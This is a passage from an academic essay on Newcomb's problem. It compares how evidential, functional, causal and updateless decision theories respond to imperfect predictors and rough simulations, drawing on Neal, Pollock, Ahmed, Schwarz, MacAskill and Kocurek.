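Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his criticism was about deciding in advance which information should affect which acts. His clarification seems right, because the agent in the example with the bug gains nothing from learning about the bug when its past self had no good instructions for that case.

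Another commenter proposed a compromise: the agent evaluates policies using the beliefs it had before any observations, but also uses everything it computes, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent refuses to pay when the mugging depends on a digit of π, but thought that such cases would be rare. However, this kind of agent also computes a weaker predictor's forecast and takes both boxes. Soto replied that other agents might still benefit from ignoring what they could compute, and that observation and calculation can't be cleanly separated.

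More recent work examines whether an updateless agent that could rewrite its own code would want to keep its decision theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives conditions under which agents using several versions of UDT would keep them. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem for the original version assumes that the agent already knows every logical truth. Such an agent would know the output of any predictor that uses no randomness, so it could never choose a policy before learning the forecast. *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to replace this assumption with a weaker condition on a logical inductor.

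## What evidential decision theory recommends as prediction gets worse

An agent that follows EDT decides at the time of choice rather than committing to a policy in advance. It uses everything it has seen and computed so far to estimate P₁, the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, and P₂, the probability that the box is full if the agent takes both. Taking both boxes adds $1,000, a thousandth of the million, so one-boxing is better exactly when P₁ − P₂ is greater than 0.001. If the predictor has the same accuracy p for both choices, the difference is 2p − 1, which gives the 0.5005 threshold again. One-boxing's advantage shrinks as accuracy falls, but it remains until accuracy reaches that threshold. One-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing at an accuracy of 0.9, $199,000 more at 0.6, and $19,000 more at 0.51.

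The predictor's method doesn't appear in this calculation, so it matters only if the agent knows something about it that changes P₁ or P₂. Even the predictor's real accuracy matters only through the agent's beliefs, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a post on Arif Ahmed's book defending EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Schwarz writes that a suitable predictor is hard to find, but that anyone who believes their choice has been predicted is already facing Newcomb's problem.

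### Prediction from categories

Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem science fiction, even when the predictor is only 90% accurate. Neal disagrees, and describes a predictor that someone with a lot of money and few scruples could build today. It sorts people into categories, measures how often each category one-boxes, and uses those frequencies to predict what others will choose. Four yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone was born in North America or has taken a philosophy course, give 16 categories. The answers don't have to cause the choice. Height, for example, might help just because it is correlated with sex.

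In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that forecast the majority choice in each category would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, Neal's predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and, at random with probability 0.139, for each person in the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of each group. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000, even though the predictor uses only one fact about each person, their category.

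The accuracy can be higher if the one-boxers are concentrated in one category. Suppose they all belong to a category that contains 10% of the population, and 40% of that category one-box. The predictor can then reach 94% accuracy for both choices by predicting one-boxing for nearly everyone in the category, even though most of them two-box.

The record is hard to get because people asked about an imaginary million may not choose as they would with a real one. Neal's predictor therefore has to lie to its first subjects. It claims some accuracy, perhaps with the help of bribed witnesses, and watches what they choose. If their choices show that it can't predict that accurately from the categories, it claims a lower accuracy to new people, and repeats this until it finds one it can achieve with people who have been told that figure. From then on it can tell participants the truth. Neal admits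 there might be no such figure above 0.5005, but he thinks that very unlikely.

A little evidence supports his view. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, who had just played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, that a program had used their answers to predict their choice in a final Newcomb problem. No such program existed, and 65% of them one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, using the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, these figures are probably too high, since the rule was fitted to the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar. But EDT needs very little accuracy to recommend one-boxing, and it would be surprising if a rule like this did no better than chance.

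### What a participant may know

Suppose a woman in the first example knows that she belongs to the larger category and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of people in that category. Her category screens off her choice from the forecast, meaning that once she knows the category, neither is evidence about the other. For her, the opaque box is therefore full with probability 0.139 whether she takes one box or both, so P₁ and P₂ are equal. EDT recommends taking both boxes, which has an expected value of $140,000, compared with $139,000 for taking only the opaque box, even though the predictor is still right about 77% of people.

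If she doesn't know her category, she can know every other number in the example and still have reason, under EDT, to one-box. Her choice is evidence about which category she is in, and the probability that the forecast matches her choice is 0.77, as it is for everyone else. She could easily not know her category if it depended on brain volume or particular genes.

She might also know her category but have no idea how its members choose, in which case her own choice is evidence about theirs. Neal works through an example with two categories, a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7, and a participant who starts out thinking that every rate of one-boxing is equally likely. If the categories are the same size, she should believe that the forecast is correct with probability exactly 0.7. If one contains 80% of people and the other 20%, the probability is 0.717 for someone in the larger category and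 0.631 for someone in the smaller.

Stronger opinions about other people can change these numbers much more. In Neal's most extreme example, a participant in the smaller category expects two-boxing to be more common in both categories. She should think the forecast is correct with probability 0.769 if she one-boxes and only 0.287 if she two-boxes. Neal no longer counts this as a genuine Newcomb problem because these figures are so far from 0.7. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because P₁ is 0.769 and P₂ is 0.713, which makes its expected payoff $55,000 higher.

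Neal thinks the biggest threat comes from what people know privately, including how their own deliberation is going. Someone who thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor could have foreseen it from her category. The predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that her argument is common within her category. Even a decision to choose at random can be too informative. Suppose half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Its predictions are then right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer before choosing that the box is full, so EDT recommends taking both boxes instead of randomising.

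Defenders of EDT also rely on screening off in the tickle defence, which replies to Nozick's case of the man with two possible fathers that the man has already noticed his scholarly leanings. This defence helps less in Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants the money. People who want the same thing and believe the same things about the boxes but choose differently must differ in how they reason, and a person usually can't tell what she will conclude until she has finished reasoning.

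### Arguing from the predictor's method

Neal thinks that anyone who clearly pictures how his realistic predictor works will take both boxes, and that EDT is wrong to recommend one-boxing here.

His main argument uses an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. It fills every participant's box if most people would one-box and leaves every box empty otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. A typical participant's choice matches the majority's with probability 0.8, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But either everyone in the population finds the million or no one does, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. The usual argument that two-boxers end up poorer therefore fails here, because nobody in the same population got richer by one-boxing.

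This is a good argument, but it depends on comparing people within a single population. Suppose there are many towns of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Across all the towns, the average one-boxer gets $800,000 and the average two-boxer gets $201,000, which matches the EDT calculation. Within each town, however, two-boxers do better. Both comparisons are correct, and the disagreement is about which should guide someone who doesn't know what kind of town she lives in.

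John Pollock had already tried to settle Newcomb's problem by asking how the predictor does it. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, held that the standard arguments on both sides are incomplete and that the predictor's method supplies what is missing, in favour of a form of CDT. As Neal recounts the argument, a predictor that isn't a magician must rely on some objective property that goes with people's choices. Say it is a gene with two variants. Now let the agent take a genetic test before choosing:

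1. If the test shows the one-boxing variant, the opaque box is full, and the agent should take both boxes.
2. If it shows the two-boxing variant, the opaque box is empty, and the agent should take both boxes.
3. The agent should therefore take both boxes without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it.

Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* discusses a version without genes. If a friend had looked into the opaque box, she would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so it seems that the agent should take both even if there is no friend.

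Ahmed accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. In the passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after getting the information. Its choice is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so one choice can be rational before the test and the other after. Anyone who insists that this change matters only if the agent also learns something about causes has assumed that EDT is false.

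Ahmed seems right about the logic. In his terms, the test result screens off the choice from the contents, and Pollock's third step applies a conclusion from a case with screening off to one without it. The step resembles the dominance argument, which also considers a full box and an empty box separately, and it will persuade the same people. Neal suggests why some people resist it. Both cases are easy to imagine with one gene, but a real category predictor would use a mix of influences, such as religion, family, books and schooling. He thinks uncertainty about these makes people reason as if their choice could affect the forecast.

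Pollock also claimed that, if the two variants are equally common, a rational two-boxer gets $501,000 on average. Neal objects that someone who believes this isn't in a Newcomb problem, since she doesn't expect two-boxing to go with an empty box. But the figure applies to an agent that takes the test, if people with either variant are equally likely to take it. Such an agent will two-box whatever the result, so EDT values a free test at $501,000. One-boxing without the test is worth $900,000 if the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, so EDT recommends refusing the free test. Neal, discussing a similar medical case, thinks that EDT would recommend paying for the information and then ignoring it, which he calls clearly irrational. EDT would recommend this only if paying were itself good news. Still, many people will find refusing free information almost as strange.

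In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Schwarz argues that each side relies on statistics that presuppose its own theory. One-boxers do better when Ahmed compares agents who have the same information when they choose, but two-boxers do better when Schwarz compares agents with the same amount in the opaque box. Schwarz concedes that he has no neutral argument for his way of comparing agents, and thinks Ahmed has none for his either.

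He also describes a bet due to the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. In either case, the agent can expect to do $1 better by betting on the Red Sox. EDT therefore always recommends the Red Sox, which loses 70 cents per bet on average, while CDT recommends the Yankees, which gains 70 cents. Ahmed answers that, given what the agent has been told, betting on the Red Sox has the better foreseeable result each time. His position is consistent, but it makes it harder for him to use long-run winnings as independent evidence for EDT.

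### An agent that roughly simulates the predictor

Pollock's test reveals the contents of the box with certainty. So does computing the forecast in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. The agent's choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. But most agents could simulate the predictor only roughly, and the simulation would sometimes be wrong. How accurate must it be before EDT recommends taking both boxes?

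Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 for both choices. The agent's simulation reports the forecast correctly with probability r, and its errors are independent of the agent's choice. Without the simulation, the odds that the box is full are 9 to 1 if the agent one-boxes and 1 to 9 if it two-boxes. By Bayes' rule, a report that the box is full multiplies both odds by r/(1 − r).

When r is 0.95, that factor is 19. The odds become 171 to 1 and 19 to 9, so

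P₁ = 171/172 ≈ 0.994

P₂ = 19/28 ≈ 0.679

The agent is now fairly confident that the box is full, but it would be much less confident if it took both boxes, because two-boxing would suggest that this was one of the times when the simulation went wrong. EDT still recommends one-boxing, by more than $314,000. Better simulations give the following results when the report is that the box is full:

| r | P₁ | P₂ | Expected payoff from one-boxing | Expected payoff from two-boxing |
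| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (useless) | 0.900 | 0.100 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.679 | $994,186 | $679,571 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 | $998,879 | $917,667 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | $999,889 | $992,071 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.9991 | $999,989 | $1,000,101 |

A report that the box is empty lowers both probabilities, to 0.321 and 0.006 when r is 0.95, but doesn't change the difference between them. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends the same choice whichever report the agent gets.

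Let e be the simulation's error rate, 1 − r. When e is small, a report of a full box makes P₁ about 1 − e/9 and P₂ about 1 − 9e, a difference of about 8.9e. EDT recommends two-boxing only when this difference is below 0.001, which requires e to be below about 0.00011, or one error in about 8,900 runs. Screening off is a matter of degree, and here it has to be nearly complete before EDT recommends two-boxing, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

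As the predictor gets less accurate, a cruder simulation is enough to make EDT switch. At an accuracy of 0.6, EDT switches when the error rate falls below about 0.12%. At 0.99, the error rate has to be below about 0.001%, because the choice is then strong evidence about the forecast and can outweigh a very reliable report.

An agent whose simulation is better than this has a reason not to run it. If the predictor's accuracy stays at 0.9, the agent expects $900,000 from one-boxing without the simulation. It knows that if it runs the simulation, it will take both boxes whatever the result, so it expects $101,000 from running it.

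But a category predictor's accuracy may not stay at 0.9, because that figure comes from people who had no simulation to consult. Below the switching point this hardly matters, since the agent one-boxes as it would have done anyway. Above it, the agent two-boxes because of the simulation rather than because of whatever distinguishes the two-boxers in its category, so its choice is much weaker evidence about the forecast. For a similar reason, Neal requires that the chance to take Pollock's test be rare and come after the prediction, since it would otherwise spoil the data the predictor uses.

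A predictor that reasons about the agent breaks the assumption more directly. Suppose it knows that the agent follows EDT and that its simulation is wrong only once in 100,000 runs. As in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, it can foresee that the agent will two-box after either report, and leave the opaque box empty. It is then right about this agent every time, not 90% of the time. If the agent took only the opaque box by a slip the predictor hadn't foreseen, that box would still be empty, so the probability of a correct prediction given one-boxing would no longer be 0.9 either.

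## How close a simulation functional decision theory requires

An EDT agent needs only the probability that the box is full given each choice. An FDT agent also needs to know why the forecast correlates with the choice. A forecast made by running an exact copy of the agent depends on the agent's decision procedure, but a forecast based on the agent's height doesn't, so FDT can recommend different choices for two equally accurate predictors. Most predictors that anyone could build would fall between these two cases.

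### What counts as dependence

Systems that compute the same function are subjunctively dependent in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense even if they share no design or history. If humans and aliens each discovered arithmetic and built calculators on opposite sides of the universe, both calculators' answers to 6288 + 1048 would depend on the same sum. A coincidental similarity does not make two systems subjunctively dependent. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris instead.

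Strictly, the definition covers only a predictor that computes exactly the agent's function, but Yudkowsky and Soares want it to cover more. They write that when the predictor's model is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated", and they compare this to the small chance that a cosmic ray has struck one of the calculators. Their diagram of Newcomb's problem shows the imperfection as a separate variable that makes the forecast wrong 1% of the time, whatever the agent chooses.

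That is a good description of a full simulation on an unreliable computer, but a rough model gives some wrong answers even when it works as designed. For example, a calculator that rounds each number to the nearest hundred before adding gives 7300 for 6288 + 1048. The definition doesn't settle whether this calculator's answer depends on the exact sum, and most approximate simulations are more like this calculator than the one damaged by cosmic rays.

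In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe an FDT agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The agent expects the twin to make the same choice because the twin is running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. They add that if a predictor runs a "decent but imperfect approximation" of the agent, the predictor's output should still vary with the agent's. They admit that nobody has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough, and that FDT needs one.

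Two of Levinstein and Soares's examples show when they would count a prediction as depending on the agent's decision procedure. In one, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this sees that the prediction doesn't depend on its procedure, and takes both boxes. In the other, Death wants to be in the same city as the agent tomorrow and looks up the agent's location in an appointment book. Death knows nothing about the agent's reasoning, but Levinstein and Soares hold that if the agent considers the book reliable, its entries depend on the agent's procedure.

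The difference seems to be whether the prediction would have changed if the agent had decided differently. Closeness can't explain it, since Death doesn't run anything like the agent either. The agent's eyes would be blue whatever the agent decided, whereas a reliable book would have listed another city. This seems a reasonable way to separate the cases, but it leaves out how the book became reliable. If its author worked from a table of eye colours, the two examples would be the same.

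In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares suggest that an agent can partly infer the dependence from its own conditional probabilities. For instance, once the agent knows its eye colour, its choice is no longer evidence about a forecast based on eye colour. This helps only if the agent knows what the predictor looked at.

### A copy, a statistic and a shortened run

An exact copy is the easy case, since FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing against it.

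Now suppose the predictor knows only which of two equally populous regions a person comes from. In the north 80% of people one-box, and in the south 20% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for every northerner and two-boxing for every southerner, so it correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. The agent doesn't know which region she comes from, so her choice is evidence about it. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

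On the natural reading of FDT, this predictor is like the one that looks at eye colour. The agent's birthplace isn't an output of her decision procedure, so she keeps the probability of a full box at 0.5 whichever choice she considers:

one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000

two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $501,000

FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, and so does CDT.

A simulation that stops early is harder to classify. Suppose the agent thinks for 2,000 steps and the predictor can afford only 1,000. The predictor runs the agent for that long and forecasts whichever choice the agent is leaning towards:

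```
AGENT(boxes):
    leaning = EARLY(boxes)          (1,000 steps)
    return LATE(boxes, leaning)     (1,000 more steps)

PREDICTOR(boxes):
    return EARLY(boxes)
```

If LATE always confirms the leaning, a predictor that skips LATE predicts as well as an exact copy with half the computation. It would be odd for FDT to require the predictor to run LATE anyway. A natural requirement is that the predictor duplicate only the part of the agent's computation that settles the choice.

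But some agents change their minds late. Suppose that after 1,000 steps the agent is impressed by how rich one-boxers are and leans towards joining them. At step 1,500 it thinks of the dominance argument. What it should do now depends on which computation we count as the shared one:

| Shared computation | Payoff from one-boxing | Payoff from two-boxing | FDT's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of AGENT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
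| Only EARLY, which leaned towards one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-box |
| Only EARLY, which leaned towards two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 | Two-box |

If the predictor counts as running a rough version of AGENT, the agent has to suppose that the forecast changes with its final choice. If the predictor counts as running only EARLY, the final choice can't alter the forecast, and the agent can take the extra $1,000 without losing anything. The last row reverses the case. The agent leans towards two-boxing and thinks of a good argument for one-boxing at step 1,500, which is too late for the argument to earn it any money.

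One could try to decide by asking whether EARLY is a decent approximation of AGENT. The answer depends on whether one measures similarity over all inputs or only the one at hand, and neither paper specifies which. Suppose LATE reverses the leaning in 5% of all the agent's decisions. EARLY then gets 95% of them right, so it seems a decent approximation over all inputs. But in this decision the agent can tell that LATE is about to reverse the leaning, so for this input the approximation is as bad as it could be.

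EDT has less trouble here because its answer follows from what the agent knows, whereas an FDT agent could know every step of both programs and still not know what to do. If an EDT agent remembers its leaning and knows where the predictor stopped, its final choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast, so it takes both boxes. If it doesn't know where the predictor stopped, its final choice is still some evidence about the forecast.

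### How little dependence is enough

Let d be the increase in the probability of a full box when an FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs one-boxing instead of two-boxing. One-boxing is better if d exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as under EDT and for the predictor that ran a full simulation only a small fraction of the time. With these payoffs, FDT doesn't require a close simulation, only some reason to think that d isn't zero.

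Such a reason can be easy to find. Defenders of FDT have pointed out that people in the same region may choose alike because some of them reason alike. Suppose 10% of the people in each region follow the agent's procedure, perhaps because they grew up with the same fairy tale. An agent who supposes that this procedure outputs one-boxing must suppose that all of them one-box too. If this raises the share of southerners who one-box from 20% to 30%, the predictor still forecasts two-boxing for southerners, and d is still zero.

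Suppose instead that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for each person at random, with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers in that person's region. The extra 10% now raises the probability of a full box by 0.1, so FDT recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff $99,000 higher. Even if only one person in 500 shared the agent's procedure, one-boxing would be better by $1,000. FDT can therefore recommend one-boxing against this predictor, which is right only 68% of the time, and two-boxing against the one with 80% accuracy.

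Doubt about the dependence can have the same effect. The general form of FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* lets an agent assign probabilities to different diagrams of what depends on what. Suppose an agent facing the original regional predictor gives probability w to a diagram in which the forecast depends on her procedure and is 80% accurate, and the remaining probability to there being no dependence. In the first diagram, her output changes the probability of a full box from 0.2 to 0.8, so d is 0.6 × w. This exceeds 0.001 when w is more than about 0.0017. The FDT agent therefore takes both boxes only if she is at least about 99.8% sure that the forecast doesn't depend on her procedure.

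### MacAskill's objections

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) objects that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. It might go by the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It might know how the agent chose before, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite shade of green, so that the agent will struggle not to pick it up. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading of FDT, these are all mere correlations, so FDT recommends two-boxing. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of possible Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting the theory.

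MacAskill mentions Demski's suggestion that FDT's defenders could accept taking both boxes in such cases. They would argue that a choice can be evidence of the prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, without the prediction depending on the agent's decision procedure, and that only the dependence should matter. MacAskill answers that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to come from how the predictor works. That is probably true for most people who like one-boxing. But following the evidence can also lead someone to choose baseball over scholarship for fear that scholarship would be a sign of having inherited a father's gene, and FDT's defenders want to avoid that choice too.

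His next objection is that FDT's advice can depend on tiny physical differences. Suppose a physical process, such as a brain lesion, makes people more likely to one-box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose a person looks at the lesion, forecasts the choice from it and puts the money in by hand. Defenders of FDT would presumably call this person a predictor and recommend one-boxing, though it seems arbitrary that adding a person to the process should change the advice. We can also imagine a long series of processes, each slightly more like a reasoning agent than the last. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change has to switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

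Defenders have replied that every theory of expected utility has such switches. If one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their order. CDT also switches when an agent becomes slightly more confident that one event causes another.

This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. If d is the degree of dependence, FDT values one-boxing over two-boxing by 1,000,000 × d − 1,000 dollars. If d rises gradually along the series, this difference passes smoothly through zero, and near that point the agent loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. But if two processes either run the same algorithm or don't, then for a predictor with 80% accuracy, d jumps from 0 to 0.6 at some point in the series. One-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $599,000 better, with hardly any physical change. The objection stands until someone explains how d can take the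 values in between.

MacAskill's deepest objection is that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same algorithm if it means "positive" in the foreign country. He thinks there is no further fact about whether their algorithms match. The same would apply to an agent and a perfect simulation of it, so FDT would recommend one-boxing or two-boxing depending on how we choose to read the simulation's output.

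The calculators themselves aren't much of a problem, because anyone who knows the answer on one can work out the answer on the other. One defender gives the example of a twin written in a programming language that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. If the agent can prove that the swap never changes what a program does, it can infer the twin's choice from its own, whether or not we call their algorithms "the same".

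This test works well for exact translations but is less useful for a rough model, since the agent can't prove that the model agrees with it. Another danger is finding too many matches. MacAskill notes that most accounts of computation allow a single physical process to run very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy matched the agent's procedure under a strange enough reading, then under FDT the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. Defenders concede that a satisfactory account would have to rule this out. They add that anyone who thinks the mind is a kind of computation also needs such an account, for example to determine which systems are suffering.

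### A simulation that almost never fails

A more accurate predictor raises a different problem. In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100, and Left is free but may contain a bomb that would burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb in Left, along with a note from the predictor saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

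EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's procedure outputs Left in this situation, the simulation almost certainly did too, and then there is no bomb.

This reasoning looks mad because the agent can see the bomb, but it follows from how FDT uses observations. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent uses an observation only to determine which input to its procedure it is deciding about, not as evidence that fixes part of the world while it compares its options. The agent therefore asks what its procedure should output on reading such a note, and still assigns the simulation its original failure rate.

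Suppose the agent values its life at $10 million and the simulation fails with probability e. An agent that would take Left on reading the note has an expected loss of e × $10 million, and one that would take Right loses about $100. FDT therefore recommends Left only if e is below 1 in 100,000, as it is in this case. If the simulation failed 1% of the time, an agent that took Left would expect to lose $100,000, so FDT would recommend Right, as the other theories do, and the case would not count against it.

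The simulation must also have included the note. If the predictor simulated the agent looking at two boxes with no note and wrote the note afterwards, she ran the procedure on a different input. An FDT agent could then output Left without the note and Right with it, which avoids the bomb and nearly always avoids paying the $100. But if the two situations are similar enough for the outputs to vary together, the agent takes Left even with the note. Whether FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb can therefore depend on the missing theory of similarity.

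MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy the principle that an agent certain of each option's outcome should take the best option. Defenders of FDT reply that, under the odds given in the problem, an agent disposed to take Left will meet a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases. They compare complaining about that case to calling a bet at those odds foolish because it lost.

The reply explains why someone might want, before the prediction, to be this kind of agent. It is less persuasive as advice to a person looking at the bomb, who has nothing left to gain from the other cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the same objection with a case in which a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed, but the victim in this case already has been. Schwarz admits that neither side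 can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Supposing something impossible

Schwarz, who reviewed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, has one main technical worry, which is that FDT asks an agent to suppose something logically impossible. Mathematicians normally accept that anything follows from a falsehood. So if a one-boxing agent's procedure output two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also be full and contain a round square.

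It is also unclear how to assign probabilities under such a supposition. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while it supposes something that arithmetic refutes, and no ordinary assignment of probabilities allows that. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer to one problem should hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed. This question is pressing when the predictor is approximate, because it may simulate the agent with $900 in the transparent box instead of $1,000, which is strictly speaking another problem with its own answer.

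FDT gives strange results if the supposition extends too widely. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. FDT therefore recommends having children. A man who follows CDT sees that his choice can't affect his father's, so he has no children and lives much better.

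Schwarz suggests that FDT could avoid impossible suppositions if the agent supposed instead that it was the kind of agent that one-boxes, since such agents are possible. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm". It can mean the particular function that the agent actually runs, whose output couldn't have been different, or it can mean whichever function the agent happens to run, just as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. On the second reading, the agent can suppose that its algorithm gives a different output without supposing anything impossible, because it could have run a different function.

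Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the second reading is enough to yield the advice FDT's defenders want. It also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they follow. The impossible suppositions return only if an agent is certain that it would be running this same function whatever the function's output. That might be true of an AI system with access to its own source code, and the work that led to FDT was partly about such systems.

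This reading would make the question about rough models easier to answer. We could replace the agent with one that one-boxes, run the predictor on it and see whether the forecast changes. The regional statistic would fail this test, because changing the agent's program doesn't change where the agent was born. A crude model would pass if its forecast responded to the replacement. The shortened run is still ambiguous, because the replacement agent could differ in EARLY or only in LATE, and we would have to decide which replacement is relevant.

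Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They thought this was no simpler, because the agent would still have to imagine every predictor of its actual function changing too. Their objection is fair for a twin on the far side of the universe, but it matters less for a predictor that examines the agent, because a different agent would have given the predictor something different to examine.

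For agents that do know their own code, Kocurek lists several existing accounts of impossible suppositions. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to ours. Others use diagrams like Pearl's but allow mathematical facts to vary in them. He prefers to treat the agent as temporarily reinterpreting its own words. If "not" means one thing in the agent's supposition and another in the theorist's laws of probability, the agent can suppose a contradiction without breaking those laws. He grants that this theory is incomplete, because context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable and nobody has explained how. An artificial agent might have to learn from experience which reinterpretations lead to the best outcomes.

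In 2026 another critic of FDT argued that, without such a theory, FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. The critic saw no possible way to say whether, if one version of an AI model had chosen differently, the next version would have too, and denied that statistical correlations could settle the question.

### Pragmatic FDT

A defender responded the same year with a version called pragmatic FDT, which avoids asking whether two algorithms are really the same. The agent starts with the choice that CDT recommends. It then looks for a correspondence between its own decisions and some other process that lets it work out either output from the other. The foreign calculator corresponds to the ordinary one because adding or removing a minus sign converts between their outputs. The agent considers what it would gain if the other process followed its decision, weights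 this by the probability that the correspondence is real, and uses CDT's calculation for the remaining probability. It keeps CDT's choice unless another option does better.

The agent can find correspondences by ordinary methods, such as comparing source code or testing whether two systems disagree on any of many inputs. The correspondence can be partial. For example, two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a low offer. The agent must also be able to use the correspondence, which excludes a match with the US economy unless someone discovers how to profit from it.

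This seems to handle the shortened run sensibly. An agent that tests EARLY against its own final choices will find they agree most of the time. When it notices LATE reversing its leaning, it has found an input on which they disagree, so it can stop assuming that they correspond and take both boxes.

The defender applies the theory to a range of predictors. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor that looks at nationality, and usually does the same against a perceptive person with good instincts. It takes one box against a full simulator, unless it can tell simulation from reality, in which case it one-boxes only in the simulation. The defender accepts that the advice switches at several points, and says this happens where a usable correspondence appears or changes.

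The verdict on the perceptive person is hard to reconcile with the theory's formula. Let p be the probability that the person's forecast follows the agent's decision. One-boxing gains $999,000 if it does and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, so one-boxing is better when p is above 0.001. A good judge of character surely has more than a 0.001 chance of following the agent's actual reasoning.

The number p measures the agent's confidence that a correspondence holds, not how strongly a rough model depends on the agent. Being certain that a model captures half of the agent's reasoning is different from being half certain that it captures all of it, but none of these proposals defines a degree of dependence that would distinguish the two. Yudkowsky and Soares call the dependence "weakened" without giving a scale, Levinstein and Soares leave similarity to future work, and Kocurek classifies reinterpretations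 only as reasonable or not. Given a number for d, FDT's calculation is as simple as EDT's, but for anything rougher than a faithful copy, the agent has to estimate d by judgement.

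## Causal decision theory when you might be the simulation

A CDT agent doesn't need to estimate how strongly a rough model depends on its decision procedure, because CDT counts only what the choice causes. So far, this has led it to take both boxes, however accurate the predictor was, on the assumption that the agent is facing the real boxes. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the simulated agent also chooses, before the predictor fills the boxes.

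### A simulation that can't tell it is one

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, asks how anyone could predict the choice so accurately. Any part of a person's memory might affect it, so he thinks that the predictor would have to measure her brain in detail and simulate her thinking. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

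1. An accurate simulation of a conscious person is conscious too. It seems to remember the same life, sees what look like the same boxes and has the same thoughts about them.
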